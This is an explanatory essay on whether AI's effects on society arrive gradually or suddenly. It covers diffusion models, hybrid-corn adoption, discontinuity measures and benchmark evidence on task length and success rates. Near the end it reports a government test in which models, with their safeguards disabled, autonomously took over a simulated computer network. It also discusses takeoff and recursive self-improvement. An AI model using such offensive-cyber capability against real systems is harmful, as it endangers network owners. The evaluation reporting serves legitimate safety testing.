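# Gradual or Sudden: How AI Disrupts Society, and the Comparison with Early COVID-19

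## What can change gradually or suddenly

People who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to transform society disagree about whether the change will be gradual or sudden. Some expect AI to spread from one industry to another over decades, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Others expect it to disrupt most kinds of work suddenly, within a few years. Some of them, like the entrepreneur Matt Shumer in *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), compare the public's position now to February 2020, weeks before COVID-19 changed daily life.

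The two sides often talk past each other, because "the change" can mean at least four different things.

### Four curves

Capability is what an AI system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Adoption, or diffusion, is the spread of use among people, firms and sectors. Societal disruption means large changes in jobs, firms, security or institutions that people must adjust to. Awareness is how far the public and institutions recognise a change and act on it. These four can follow different curves over time.

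Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's path from the laboratory to the economy more finely, into the invention of methods, the development of products, the decision to use a product and, finally, diffusion. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on their paper, describes diffusion as changes to processes, organisational structures, laws and norms. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan matches the stages with different kinds of measurement: benchmarks (standard tests) for methods, studies of how much a product helps its users for products, surveys for early use, and economic indicators for the long adaptation afterwards. A benchmark score therefore cannot show how AI affects employment. Measuring awareness requires separate evidence, such as opinion polls or the dates on which governments act.

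An AI system's abilities can improve gradually while its effect on jobs arrives suddenly and public attention comes later still. Suppose that a translation firm employs forty people to turn German machine manuals into English. Every month the manager runs the newest AI system on a sample of manuals and counts the pages that need no correction. The share starts at 50% in January and rises by two percentage points every month. The firm doesn't use the AI translations at first, because its main customer refuses machine drafts until 90% of pages need no correction. In September of the second year the share reaches 90%. The customer changes its terms, the firm hands the manuals to the AI system, and thirty translators lose their jobs that month. A year later a national newspaper runs a long article on the collapse of the translation trade, and the labour ministry opens an inquiry.

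In this story, capability rises at a steady rate for twenty months. Adoption and disruption stay flat over the same period, then rise all at once. Awareness does not increase until a year after the layoffs. An engineer who had seen only the test results would be right to call the change in capability gradual, and a dismissed translator would be right to call the disruption sudden.

A sudden leap in capability can also produce a slow decline in jobs. This would have happened if a new system had raised the share from 50% to 95% overnight, but the contracts of the firm's fifty customers had expired one by one over five years.

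The comparison with February 2020 is mostly a claim that awareness lags far behind a change already under way. Someone can accept that claim and still think adoption will take decades, or reject it and still expect a shock.

### What counts as sudden

The word "sudden" has no fixed meaning until the speaker says over what period, for whom, and compared with what.

The period matters because any change looks abrupt on a coarse enough scale. A weekly graph of the translation firm's staff shows a sudden drop. A graph with one point per decade would show forty people and then ten, whether the thirty left together or one at a time.

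Whether a change looks gradual or sudden depends just as much on the unit being measured. If a thousand such firms each had a customer with a different standard, each firm would lose most of its translators in a single month, but the months would differ, so the national number of translators would fall gradually over several years. In a town that depends on one of the firms, the loss would be as sudden as a plant closure.

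AI Impacts, a research group that collects historical evidence relevant to AI forecasts, needed a definition of a sudden break in a trend that was strict enough to apply to ships, bridges and explosives alike. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what one would expect from extrapolation, and measures it by how many years early the progress came. The group's *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. Five years ago, a quantity stood at 600 units and had been growing by two units a year. Now a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals a hundred years of progress at the old rate, and since only five years have passed, the discontinuity is 95 years. The group counts anything above ten years as moderate and anything above a hundred as large.

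The group points out that, because the measure subtracts elapsed time, it would show no discontinuity if nothing happened for a century and then the whole century's expected progress arrived at once. People alive that year would surely call the change sudden. The measure captures departure from a trend, which is only part of what people mean by "sudden."

Whether a change counts as sudden also depends on which trend the analyst picks. AI Impacts examined the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest battleships between 1637 and 1876. Under the usual assumption that growth is linear or exponential, it found eleven discontinuities, or jumps ahead of the trend, of ten to a hundred years. With a hyperbolic curve, on which the growth rate itself keeps rising, none of the eleven exceeds ten years. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous civilian steamship, came out about 400 years ahead of the exponential trend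 and 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic one. To avoid reading too much into a poor fit, the group calls a discontinuity "robust" only if a researcher judged that the earlier trend was clear and the new point broke with it.

Whether a change looks gradual or sudden can also depend on which quantity is measured. For the cotton gin, a machine that removes the seeds from cotton, AI Impacts lists several quantities one could plot, including the amount of cotton a worker can gin in a day, the number of gins in use and the value of cotton. These correspond roughly to capability, adoption and economic effect, and a jump in one does not necessarily mean a jump in the others.

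A step change is a rise or fall within a short stated period that is far larger than expected from the earlier trend. The threshold for "far larger" depends on the purpose. Ten years' worth of progress at once is a sensible threshold for the history of technology, but it is probably too high for employment. Five years' worth of ordinary job losses in a single year could already overwhelm a retraining programme that a government had sized for the ordinary rate.

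### Speed and shape

A change can be very fast without happening in steps. In *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander illustrates this with Mount Everest, where every spot on the face is only slightly higher or lower than the spot a millimetre away, yet nobody would want to ski down it. He was describing a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI takes about three years to progress along a continuous curve from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. A change can also happen in steps but slowly, as when a school buys new textbooks once every ten years.

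"Gradual" is best kept for a change that stays close to its trend and is slow enough for the people affected to adjust as it happens. A smooth, steep rise stays close to its trend but is too fast for them to adjust. It isn't a step change either, and forcing it into one of the two categories causes much confusion.

AI researchers have had this trouble with the word "takeoff", their term for the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test for a "slow" takeoff: the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This is slow only compared with a sharper takeoff. *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that "slow" here means "smooth", and that a smooth takeoff may well finish earlier. On a smooth path, AI systems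 help build their successors throughout, whereas on a sharp one they contribute little until near the end. The post raises the concern that policymakers will hear "slow" and conclude that they have plenty of time. Commenters added that a smooth path can still be hard to predict if the rate of new ideas varies a lot, and that a takeoff that begins many years from now can still be short.

*AI 2027*, the best-known forecast on the "sudden" side, is a detailed scenario of very rapid progress. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which both camps wrote together in 2025, its forecasters write that they expect progress to be continuous and to accelerate sharply around the time AI systems automate AI research. Evidence that capability has risen smoothly so far therefore does not refute their forecast. Evidence that the acceleration will not come, or that it will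 not carry over into the world outside the laboratory, would count against it.

Smooth growth in one part of an economy can look abrupt in the total. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates this by splitting the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. As an example with invented numbers, if the AI part starts at 1% of output and doubles every year while the rest stays constant, the whole economy grows by 1% in the first year, 2% in the second and about 39% in the seventh. Anyone who followed only total output would think that something had happened around year five, even though the AI part's growth rate never changed.

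### Exponential growth and the S-curve

That AI sector was growing exponentially, meaning that it grew by a constant percentage in each period and always took the same time to double. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that exponential growth seems slow at first and explosive later because each doubling adds as much growth as all previous history. The same paper notes that people tend to expect change to follow a straight line. People who expect this will underestimate exponential growth for a long time and then experience its later stages as a sudden break, even though the growth rate is constant.

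Nothing that spreads through a finite population can double forever. An S-curve starts slowly, speeds up, and levels off as it nears a ceiling. The usual model is the logistic function, in which the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling the quantity has reached. The curve is steepest at its inflection point, halfway to the ceiling.

The table shows how many firms use a hypothetical software tool that starts with one firm. In the first column, the number doubles every quarter without limit. The other two columns show logistic curves that start at the same pace but level off, one at 1,000 firms and the other at 10,000.

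| Quarter | Constant doubling | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 126 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 891 | 4,503 |

Nobody could tell the columns apart through the fifth quarter, because when 3% of the possible users have the tool, the ceiling slows growth by only about 3%, which is less than the error in any ordinary survey. By the thirteenth quarter the columns differ by a factor of nine. The early figures contain almost no information about the ceiling, which is what a forecaster most wants to know.

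Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, also argue that, in general, data alone cannot rule out either continued exponential growth in AI capability or a plateau. They add that if overall capability is the product of several components, each on its own S-curve, and the components mature one after another, the total keeps growing roughly exponentially, at a declining rate, until the last component passes its inflection point. Capability could then have grown exponentially for a long time even though every underlying technique had reached its own limit, and the trend would continue only as long as someone kept finding the next technique. A forecaster therefore needs a reason from outside the data, such as a known physical limit or a known new source of growth.

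Growth can also be faster than exponential. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the path from human-level AI to AI far beyond it, describes hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate itself rises as the quantity grows. One possible cause it gives is recursive self-improvement, where AI systems do the work of making better AI systems. Mathematically, a hyperbolic curve reaches infinity on a finite date, but limits usually slow the growth long before then, so the curve is again S-shaped. According to the paper, results also may not follow the same curve as inputs, since exponential growth in effective computing power may produce anything from linear to exponential growth in capability.

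### Deciding when to prepare

Suppose one of the thirty translators needed eighteen months to retrain. To be ready by the September of the layoffs, that translator had to start in March of the first year, when the AI system got 54% of pages right and nobody at the firm had lost a job. Someone who knew the test results and the customer's 90% rule could have worked out the date of the layoffs by extending a straight line through the results. Someone who watched the firm's headcount would have had no warning, and someone who relied on the newspapers would have heard a year too late. But the results in March would have looked the same if the system had later levelled off at 85%, in which case the layoffs would not have happened and the translator would have retrained for nothing.

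Firms and governments face the same problem with longer delays. A firm that signs a five-year lease or hires a class of trainees is betting on how quickly its trade will adopt AI. A government has to draft laws, fund colleges and decide how much unemployment insurance must pay out in a bad year. Existing programmes may cope with 100,000 job losses spread over ten years but not with the same number in one quarter. CFG's *AI labour shocks* argues for preparing for the transition even if workers eventually find new ways to contribute, because the period in between could be highly disruptive.

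Matthias Mertens, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sees smooth progress in AI as a reason for hope. "Because the change is gradual, there is a window to adapt," he told Murray in *How will AI automation hit*. This inference is reasonable for AI's capabilities, but it applies to jobs only if adoption is smooth too. Mertens also cautions that a system's success rate on a set of tasks does not mean that firms can or should automate that share of them today.

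One drawback of a smooth rise is that there is never an obvious day to act. A jump gets people's attention, though possibly too late to be of use. Mertens likens the progress of AI to water rising step by step around everyone on a beach. Shumer, who expects a shock, likens it to noticing that the water has reached one's chest, but both are describing a gradual rise. Whether such a rise leaves time to adapt depends on how fast AI progresses compared with how long a translator needs to retrain or a parliament needs to pass a law.

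## How separate adoption curves add up to a slow or a fast change

A country's use of AI is the sum of its use in hospitals, law firms, farms, warehouses and every other sector. If each sector follows its own S-curve, the pace of the national total depends on how fast each one adopts AI and on how close together in time they adopt it, and the timing can matter far more.

### The logistic function

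The logistic function gives the share of a sector that has adopted a technology by time t:

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − m)))

K is the ceiling, m is the midpoint (the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling), and b is the initial growth rate, before the ceiling slows it.

The formula also gives the time adoption takes to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, which is the main part of the change. At 10%, the denominator equals 10, so e^(−b(t − m)) equals 9 and the date is ln 9 / b before the midpoint. At 90%, the exponential term equals 1/9 and the date is ln 9 / b after the midpoint. The rise therefore takes 2 ln 9 / b, or about 4.4 divided by the growth rate. A sector with a growth rate of 1.1 a year needs four years, and one with a growth rate of 0.44 needs ten.

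In the four-year sector, the ratio of adopters to non-adopters triples every year, so it rises 81-fold over the four years, from 1:9 to 9:1. Adoption rises fastest at the midpoint, at a rate of bK/4 a year. If the ceiling K is 100%, that is about 27% of the sector's activity per year.

### Imitation and thresholds

*Innovation and Diffusion* (2004), a survey by the economist Bronwyn Hall of research on how technologies spread, describes two leading explanations of the S-shape. One is that people learn about a technology from those who already use it. The other is that people gain different amounts from it, so it becomes worth buying at different times for different people.

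Imitation leads almost directly to the logistic curve. Suppose that people meet at random, and that a fixed share of meetings between a user and a non-user ends with the non-user adopting. Such meetings are rare at first, when there are few users, and at the end, when few non-users remain. They are most common when half the population has adopted.

The very first user, though, has nobody to imitate. The Bass model, which marketers use to forecast sales, solves this by letting some people buy without imitating anyone. It comes from *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), which tested it on sales data for eleven products. If F is the share of eventual buyers who have already bought, the rest buy at the rate

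p + qF

The coefficient of innovation, p, is the rate at which non-owners buy regardless of what others do, for example because of an advertisement. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures the influence of existing owners. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.4, non-owners buy at a rate of 1% a year at launch and 21% a year once half of the eventual buyers own the product. If p is zero, adoption follows the logistic curve with growth rate q. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of marketing course notes, gives an average q between 0.38 and 0.53 and an average p between 0.0007 and 0.03. By the rule above, and ignoring p, adoption would take about 8 to 12 years to rise from 10% to 90% at those values of q.

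The economic historian Paul David worked out the other explanation in the 1960s while studying the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine for harvesting grain. As David (2003) recalls in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, a reaper cost the same whatever the size of the farm, so it was profitable only above a certain acreage. Farmers with the most grain bought first. As the machine improved and became cheaper relative to labour, the minimum acreage fell. If most farms are medium-sized, a steadily falling minimum reaches a few large farms, then many medium-sized ones, then the few small ones. This produces an S-curve even if every farmer knows all about reapers from the start.

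Demonstrations and publicity speed up adoption if people lack information, but they have little effect on someone who knows the technology well and is right to wait. The translation firm in the previous section was waiting for a threshold, so more information would not have made it lay people off sooner.

The adoption curve alone is often a poor guide to which explanation is right. Cabral, in *Equilibrium, epidemic and catastrophe*, shows that both explanations can produce very similar curves and suggests looking at how heavily each adopter uses the technology. If the technology's value does not depend on how many others have it, average use should fall over time when the people who gain most adopt first, and stay constant when adoption spreads by chance contact. Young (2009), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, argues, however, that each kind of process leaves a characteristic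 "footprint" on the curve's shape.

### Hybrid corn

In *Hybrid Corn*, the classic study of separate adoption curves, Griliches (1957) fitted logistic curves to the share of corn acreage that farmers planted with hybrid seed, which breeders make by crossing inbred lines. He fitted a curve for each of 31 US states and 132 smaller districts, and described each by its start date, growth rate and ceiling. He defined the start as the date when a place reached 10% of its ceiling.

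| State | Start | Growth rate per year | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling | Ceiling (share of corn acreage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 4.3 | 100% |
| Texas | 1944 | 0.55 | 8.0 | 78% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 8.8 | 80% |

Hybrid corn went from 6% of Iowa's corn acreage in 1935 to 90% in 1940. The country as a whole took far longer. *The Impact of the 1936 Corn Belt Drought* (Sutch, 2011) reports that hybrids covered about 0.1% of the nation's corn acreage in 1933, 70% in the mid-1940s and 96.3% in 1960.

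Griliches traced the start dates to the seed producers. Breeders had to develop separate varieties for each climate and soil, and companies went first to where farmers grew the most corn. Griliches's *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960) warns against blaming southern farmers for being slow, since good hybrids only began to appear in the South in the mid-1940s. He attributed the growth rates mainly to profit. Hybrids raised yields by roughly the same percentage everywhere, so good land gained more bushels per acre than poor land. Ceilings were low where many farmers could expect no return, as in dry western Kansas and Nebraska.

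Rural sociologists objected that he had neglected education, habit and social ties. He replied that these could well decide which farmer adopted first but varied too little between regions to explain the regional pattern. Hall concludes that both kinds of factor probably mattered, though the economic ones alone explained the differences between states fairly well.

His figures for Illinois show how adding places together flattens a curve. The state's growth rate was 0.79, which means adoption took 5.6 years to rise from 10% to 90%. Seven of the nine districts he lists were faster, and the fastest took 3.7 years. But the earliest district started about four years before the latest, so the state total rose more slowly than adoption in most of its districts.

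### The same speed in every sector, with different timing

Suppose an economy consists of many sectors of equal size. In each one, AI use rises toward 100% along a logistic curve, taking four years to go from 10% to 90%. The dates when sectors reach 50% follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of eight years, so about two thirds of the sectors reach 50% within eight years of the average date.

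The national curve follows from treating each unit of activity as having a date when it switches to AI. Within a four-year sector, these dates have a standard deviation of 1.65 years. Between sectors, the standard deviation is 8 years. The variances add, so the national standard deviation is √(8² + 1.65²), or about 8.2 years. The middle 80% of a bell curve spans 2.56 standard deviations, so the middle 80% of activity takes about 21 years to switch. At the peak, about 5% of all activity switches per year.

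If the midpoints have a standard deviation of only one year, the same calculation gives a national standard deviation of 1.9 years. National adoption goes from 10% to 90% in about five years, and at the peak 22% of all activity switches in a year.

| Standard deviation of midpoints | National time from 10% to 90% | Peak share switching per year | Sectors between 10% and 90% at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
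| 0 years | 4 years | 27% | 100% |
| 1 year | 5 years | 22% | 95% |
| 4 years | 11 years | 9% | 38% |
| 8 years | 21 years | 5% | 20% |

An accountant or a warehouse worker would go through the same four-year change in every row. The last column shows how the rows differ in the number of sectors changing at once. When the midpoints are eight years apart by this measure, four in five sectors have either barely started changing or nearly finished at the national peak. When they are one year apart, almost every sector is partway through its change at the same time.

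Speeding up change within each sector does little to speed up the national change when the sectors' timing is spread out. If each sector in the bottom row took two years instead of four, the national change would finish only about four months sooner. Even if every sector switched overnight, the country would need more than twenty years. A report that AI has transformed one trade in eighteen months is therefore weak evidence about how long the whole economy will take.

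It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake. Someone who fitted a logistic curve to the national total in the bottom row would get a growth rate of 0.21, about a fifth of the true rate in each sector, and might tell a hospital or a bank that it had two decades to adjust. David makes a similar point about corn. Pooling all the states would give a much flatter curve, which on Griliches's reading would suggest that hybrid seed was less profitable than it was.

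The labour-market commentator Guy Berger expects something like the bottom row. In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, he predicts that the total change will take years and probably decades, as a long sequence of "irregularly staggered occasionally-rapid transitions". This is a judgement about timing. Someone who expects a national shock could still accept what he implies about how fast a single occupation can change.

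### What would bring sectors together or spread them out

A single model release could lead many sectors to reach the midpoints of their adoption curves at about the same time. Griliches called hybrid corn the invention of a method of inventing because every region needed its own variety, but AI developers can sell the same general-purpose model to a law firm, a bank and a hospital on the same day. If all three were waiting for the same level of reliability, they would all start adopting once a release reached it. In David's threshold model, adoption takes time only because adopters differ, so identical firms would all adopt on the same date.

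Still, most sectors need more than the bare model. Hospitals and builders keep very different records, so someone has to turn the model into a product that works with each. AI products will probably spread first between sectors with similar work, such as law and insurance, and reach mining and fishing later. Corn seed followed a similar pattern, spreading faster from east to west than from north to south, because places at the same latitude have similar growing seasons and could often use the same varieties.

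Shared software also pushes sectors to adopt AI at similar times. Firms in different trades use the same email, spreadsheet and accounting programs, and a vendor can add AI to all of them in one update. The effect is stronger if each user benefits from others using the software too. Cabral shows that when such network effects are strong, or when potential users are much alike, a smooth fall in cost can lead to a sudden jump in adoption. His example is the fax machine, which was on sale in the United States by the mid-1960s but became much more common only around 1987. AI agents that negotiate with other firms' agents might have the same property, since such an agent is worth little until suppliers and customers have one too.

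A shared economic shock can move everyone's threshold in the same year. By Sutch's figures, hybrid seed cost an Iowa farmer about $2 per acre in the early 1930s, when corn sold for 32 cents a bushel. The seed had to add more than six bushels per acre to pay for itself, but most farmers could expect fewer than four. At the late-1920s price of around 80 cents, two and a half bushels would have been enough. So a recovery in corn prices could make the seed worth buying for thousands of farmers at once.

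Sutch puts more weight on the drought of 1936, when hybrids in many parts of Iowa yielded about twice as much as other corn. In Illinois, the hybrid share of acreage rose by 22 percentage points the following year. This explanation is disputed. *Yield Performance of Corn under Heat Stress* (Meyers and Rhode, 2020) found that hybrids tolerated heat better in Iowa but not in the other states it examined, so the drought may have persuaded farmers elsewhere to expect an advantage that hybrids did not have in their states. For AI, the comparable shock could be a recession that forces firms in many sectors to cut costs in the same year.

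Regulation usually spreads out the dates when sectors adopt AI, because medicine, aviation and banking have separate regulators that decide at different times. But a rule that delays every sector by five years moves the whole national curve five years later without making it less steep, and a law that lifts a general ban on a fixed day could synchronise sectors that would otherwise have started years apart.

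Liability slows adoption by making it more valuable to wait. Hall points out that most of the cost of adopting a technology comes at the start and cannot be recovered, so firms have a reason to hold off while the benefits are uncertain. A clinic that could be sued over an AI system's diagnosis has a strong reason to let other clinics go first. Courts settle liability questions one field at a time, so a ruling about medical software may do little to help an engineering firm judge its own risk.

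Physical work adds further delays. A firm can give every office worker a chatbot in a week, but a robot needs floor space, wiring and maintenance, and a factory may prefer to wait until its present machines wear out. Hall cites estimates by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that even an office computer system costs a firm about ten times as much as the equipment, once changes such as training and reorganisation are included. Because factories have machines of different ages, they would face such costs in different years.

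### Limits of the model

The worked example fixes every sector's midpoint in advance, but real sectors influence one another. According to Sutch, the surge in seed sales after 1936 paid for research that produced better varieties, which persuaded farmers who had not been convinced by the drought. Early adoption of AI could similarly pay for cheaper and better systems that lead later sectors to adopt it sooner, and the midpoints would then be closer together than they first appeared.

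Feedback can also slow adoption. David notes that buyers who expect a machine to improve soon may put off buying it. Hall adds that older technologies often improve under competition, as sailing ships did in the nineteenth century. The logistic curve includes none of these feedbacks. Griliches later acknowledged that his curve treated time as essentially exogenous, meaning that adoption changes with time regardless of what firms and farmers do.

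The ceiling, the level at which adoption stops rising, is also hard to estimate early. Griliches plotted each state's figures on special graph paper and tried different ceilings until the points formed a straight line. This worked because the switch to hybrid corn was largely over in most states by the 1950s, and he still warned that better hybrids or changes in the corn market would shift the ceilings. Anyone fitting a curve to AI adoption in its early years has only the first part of the curve, where very different ceilings look alike, as the table in the previous section showed. *Product Adoption and Diffusion* warns that models with fixed parameters, such as the Bass model, tend to underestimate the size of the eventual market.

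Staggered adoption across sectors makes this problem worse. In *The Diffusion of Innovations*, Trajtenberg and Yitzhaki argue that assuming a logistic curve can seriously bias estimates, and a sum of logistic curves is not usually logistic. Suppose a tenth of the economy adopts AI around year 0 and the rest around year 15, with every sector again taking four years. National adoption reaches 9.9% in year 4 and only 10.4% in year 10. A forecaster who fitted a single S-curve in year 8 would get an excellent fit with a ceiling of 10%, even though half of the remaining economy would switch by year 15.

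## Whether AI capability rises smoothly or in jumps

The translation firm's AI system improved by two percentage points every month, so the manager could predict from tests, well in advance, when it would reach 90%. Real systems may improve less steadily. If one release fails on almost every manual and the next succeeds on almost all of them, the translators get no warning from tests of the earlier release, and every firm that was waiting for the same level of reliability can adopt AI at the same time.

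### The MIT FutureTech study

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech (2026) looked for sudden leaps in AI capability across thousands of ordinary work tasks. They call abrupt jumps on narrow sets of tasks "crashing waves" and continuous improvement across many tasks "rising tides."

The study started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. OpenAI's GPT-4 reviewed the catalogue's 18,786 tasks and estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time on 11,768 of them. GPT-5 then wrote short, self-contained examples of these tasks. The results so far cover 6,648 tasks and 12,078 examples. For each example, five models from a set of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025 each wrote an answer of at most 700 words.

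American workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A 7 meant a manager could use the answer without changes, an 8 meant it matched an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better. The workers also estimated how long each task would take a person. Of about 61,000 ratings, 60% were 7 or higher, just under 50% were 8 or higher, and 27% were 9.

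Mertens and colleagues then fitted a logistic curve to the chance of a 7 or better:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α + β log₁₀ T)))

This is the function that describes adoption over time, with the length of the task, T, in place of the date. α sets the height of the curve and β its slope, which came out at −0.27. Making a task ten times longer therefore lowers the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures) by 0.27. From a success rate of 60%, that is a drop of about 6.6 percentage points, so the models were only slightly worse at a ten-hour task than at a one-hour task.

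Newer models' success rates rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year across tasks that take a person anywhere from five minutes to 24 hours. On tasks that take an hour and a half, the best models succeeded about 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. By contrast, large models beat small ones of the same age mostly on short tasks.

If the trend continued, by 2030 AI would give usable answers to most of these tasks 88% to 97% of the time, and better answers than an average worker 78% to 91% of the time. Mertens and colleagues regard these figures as an upper bound because they doubt that the computing power behind AI can keep growing as it has.

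### Why the slope matters

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had earlier found a much steeper curve. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed human experts on software and reasoning tasks and found that the time they took strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. It summarises each model by its time horizon, the length of task, measured in human time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about a later revision, puts the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months, or roughly a tenfold increase per year.

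When Mertens and colleagues fitted their equation to METR's data, they got a slope of −1.08, four times as steep as the slope from their own data. The slope determines how sudden a given improvement feels to the people who do the work. If a model's reach grows tenfold, it does ten-hour tasks as well as it used to do one-hour tasks. The whole curve moves one unit along the logarithmic scale, and the log-odds of success at any fixed task length rise by the size of the slope. The table shows the effect near the middle of the curve. Its last column shows how long it would take for the success rate on a task to rise from 20% to 80% if reach doubled every three and a half months.

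| Slope | Success at a fixed length when reach grows tenfold | Time from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| −0.27 (MIT FutureTech) | from 53% to 60% | 10 years |
| −1.08 (METR's data) | from 37% to 63% | 2.5 years |
| −3 (hypothetical) | from 18% to 82% | 11 months |

A worker in the top row would see AI get somewhat better each year over most of a decade. A worker in the bottom row would see it go from usually failing to usually succeeding in less than a year, although the underlying progress is the same. METR's slope lies between the two. Two and a half years is quick for someone who has to change careers, but it isn't a jump between one release and the next. A single model's curve can be steeper than one fitted to many models, though Mertens and colleagues found little sign of this in their data.

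The table also shows why doubling times are a poor headline measure. On the MIT tasks, reach doubled every 2.7 months, a shorter doubling time than METR's. But when success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer, a small improvement in success greatly extends reach, so Mertens and colleagues prefer to report success rates. Reach depends just as heavily on how much reliability the user needs. The best models achieved a 60% success rate on 90-minute tasks by mid-2024, but they never achieved 80% on tasks longer than about five minutes during the study.

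### Why the two curves differ

The MIT researchers considered several explanations for the gap. METR's tasks include some that take a person only seconds, which models nearly always get right, but leaving out the shortest ones changed the slope only from −1.08 to −0.99. Workers may have misjudged how long tasks take, which would flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole gap.

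Mertens and colleagues think the kind of work matters more. In their model, a task is a chain of steps that must all go right, and the curve is steep where longer tasks contain many more such steps. One bug can stop a program from running, but a memo with one weak paragraph may still be good enough. The slopes also varied within their own data, from −0.39 in personal care and service to roughly zero in about half of the 22 groups of occupations. AI progress may therefore be gradual in some kinds of work and sudden in others, even for models released on the same day.

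The study's method could also make progress look smoother than it is. The average task would take a person more than ten hours, but the raters read only a few hundred words. A reader can easily accept a fluent answer containing a mistake that a compiler or an auditor would catch. The word limit could have had the opposite effect by making answers to long tasks worse, although most answers were well under the limit.

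The study also covers only work that fits into a written prompt, so no model had to find a missing file, operate a program or ask a colleague what the client wanted. The study used GPT-4 to choose its pool of tasks, which may therefore contain too many that suit language models. The newest model tested dates from August 2025, so the data can't show whether the pattern held for the much stronger models of 2026.

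Evidence from 2026 supports the idea that AI improves more slowly at messy work. METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), included tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models had to design new tests for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

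Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's time horizons with data from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the one for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. One would expect such a gap if the curve of success rate against task length is flatter for real work than for benchmarks, since on a flat curve only short tasks reach 80% success.

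### How a pass mark can create a jump

Suppose a job has a hundred steps and a single mistake ruins it. One model gets a step wrong one time in twenty, and each new model makes half as many mistakes as the one before. The first model completes the job 0.6% of the time, and its successors complete it 8%, 28%, 53% and 73% of the time. Someone who counted mistakes per step would see steady improvement and could predict the next model's score, while someone who counted only finished jobs would see a useless system become fairly dependable within a few releases.

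Researchers have argued for years about leaps in capability that appear when developers make models larger. Mertens and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo for the view that some of these leaps may come partly from this kind of scoring.

The leap is therefore a poor guide to how fast the technology is improving, but it is still real for the user. A customer who rejects any manual with an error needs the whole manual to be correct. An intruder who needs 100 steps to break into a network fails if they complete only 95.

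The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a jump in capability in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never took over the network, but the company's next two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, did so without human help in every run they completed. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. These conditions made the attack easier than a real one, but the difference between the models is still just as striking.

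The difference is much smaller on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 162 and GPT-6 Astra 166. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since 2024, so a four-point gain represents three to four months of progress at that rate. By this measure, GPT-6 Astra was a small step, but a company whose network resembled the institute's range would have gone from safe to exposed in that one step.

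Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made of interactive environments, rose almost as abruptly. When the test came out in March 2026, humans could solve all of its environments and the best models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. Models may have been improving before they could earn any points, so their ability may have risen more gradually than their scores. The 100% also came from a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. Nearly 30 points of the rise therefore depended on the software around the model, which a developer can change quickly.

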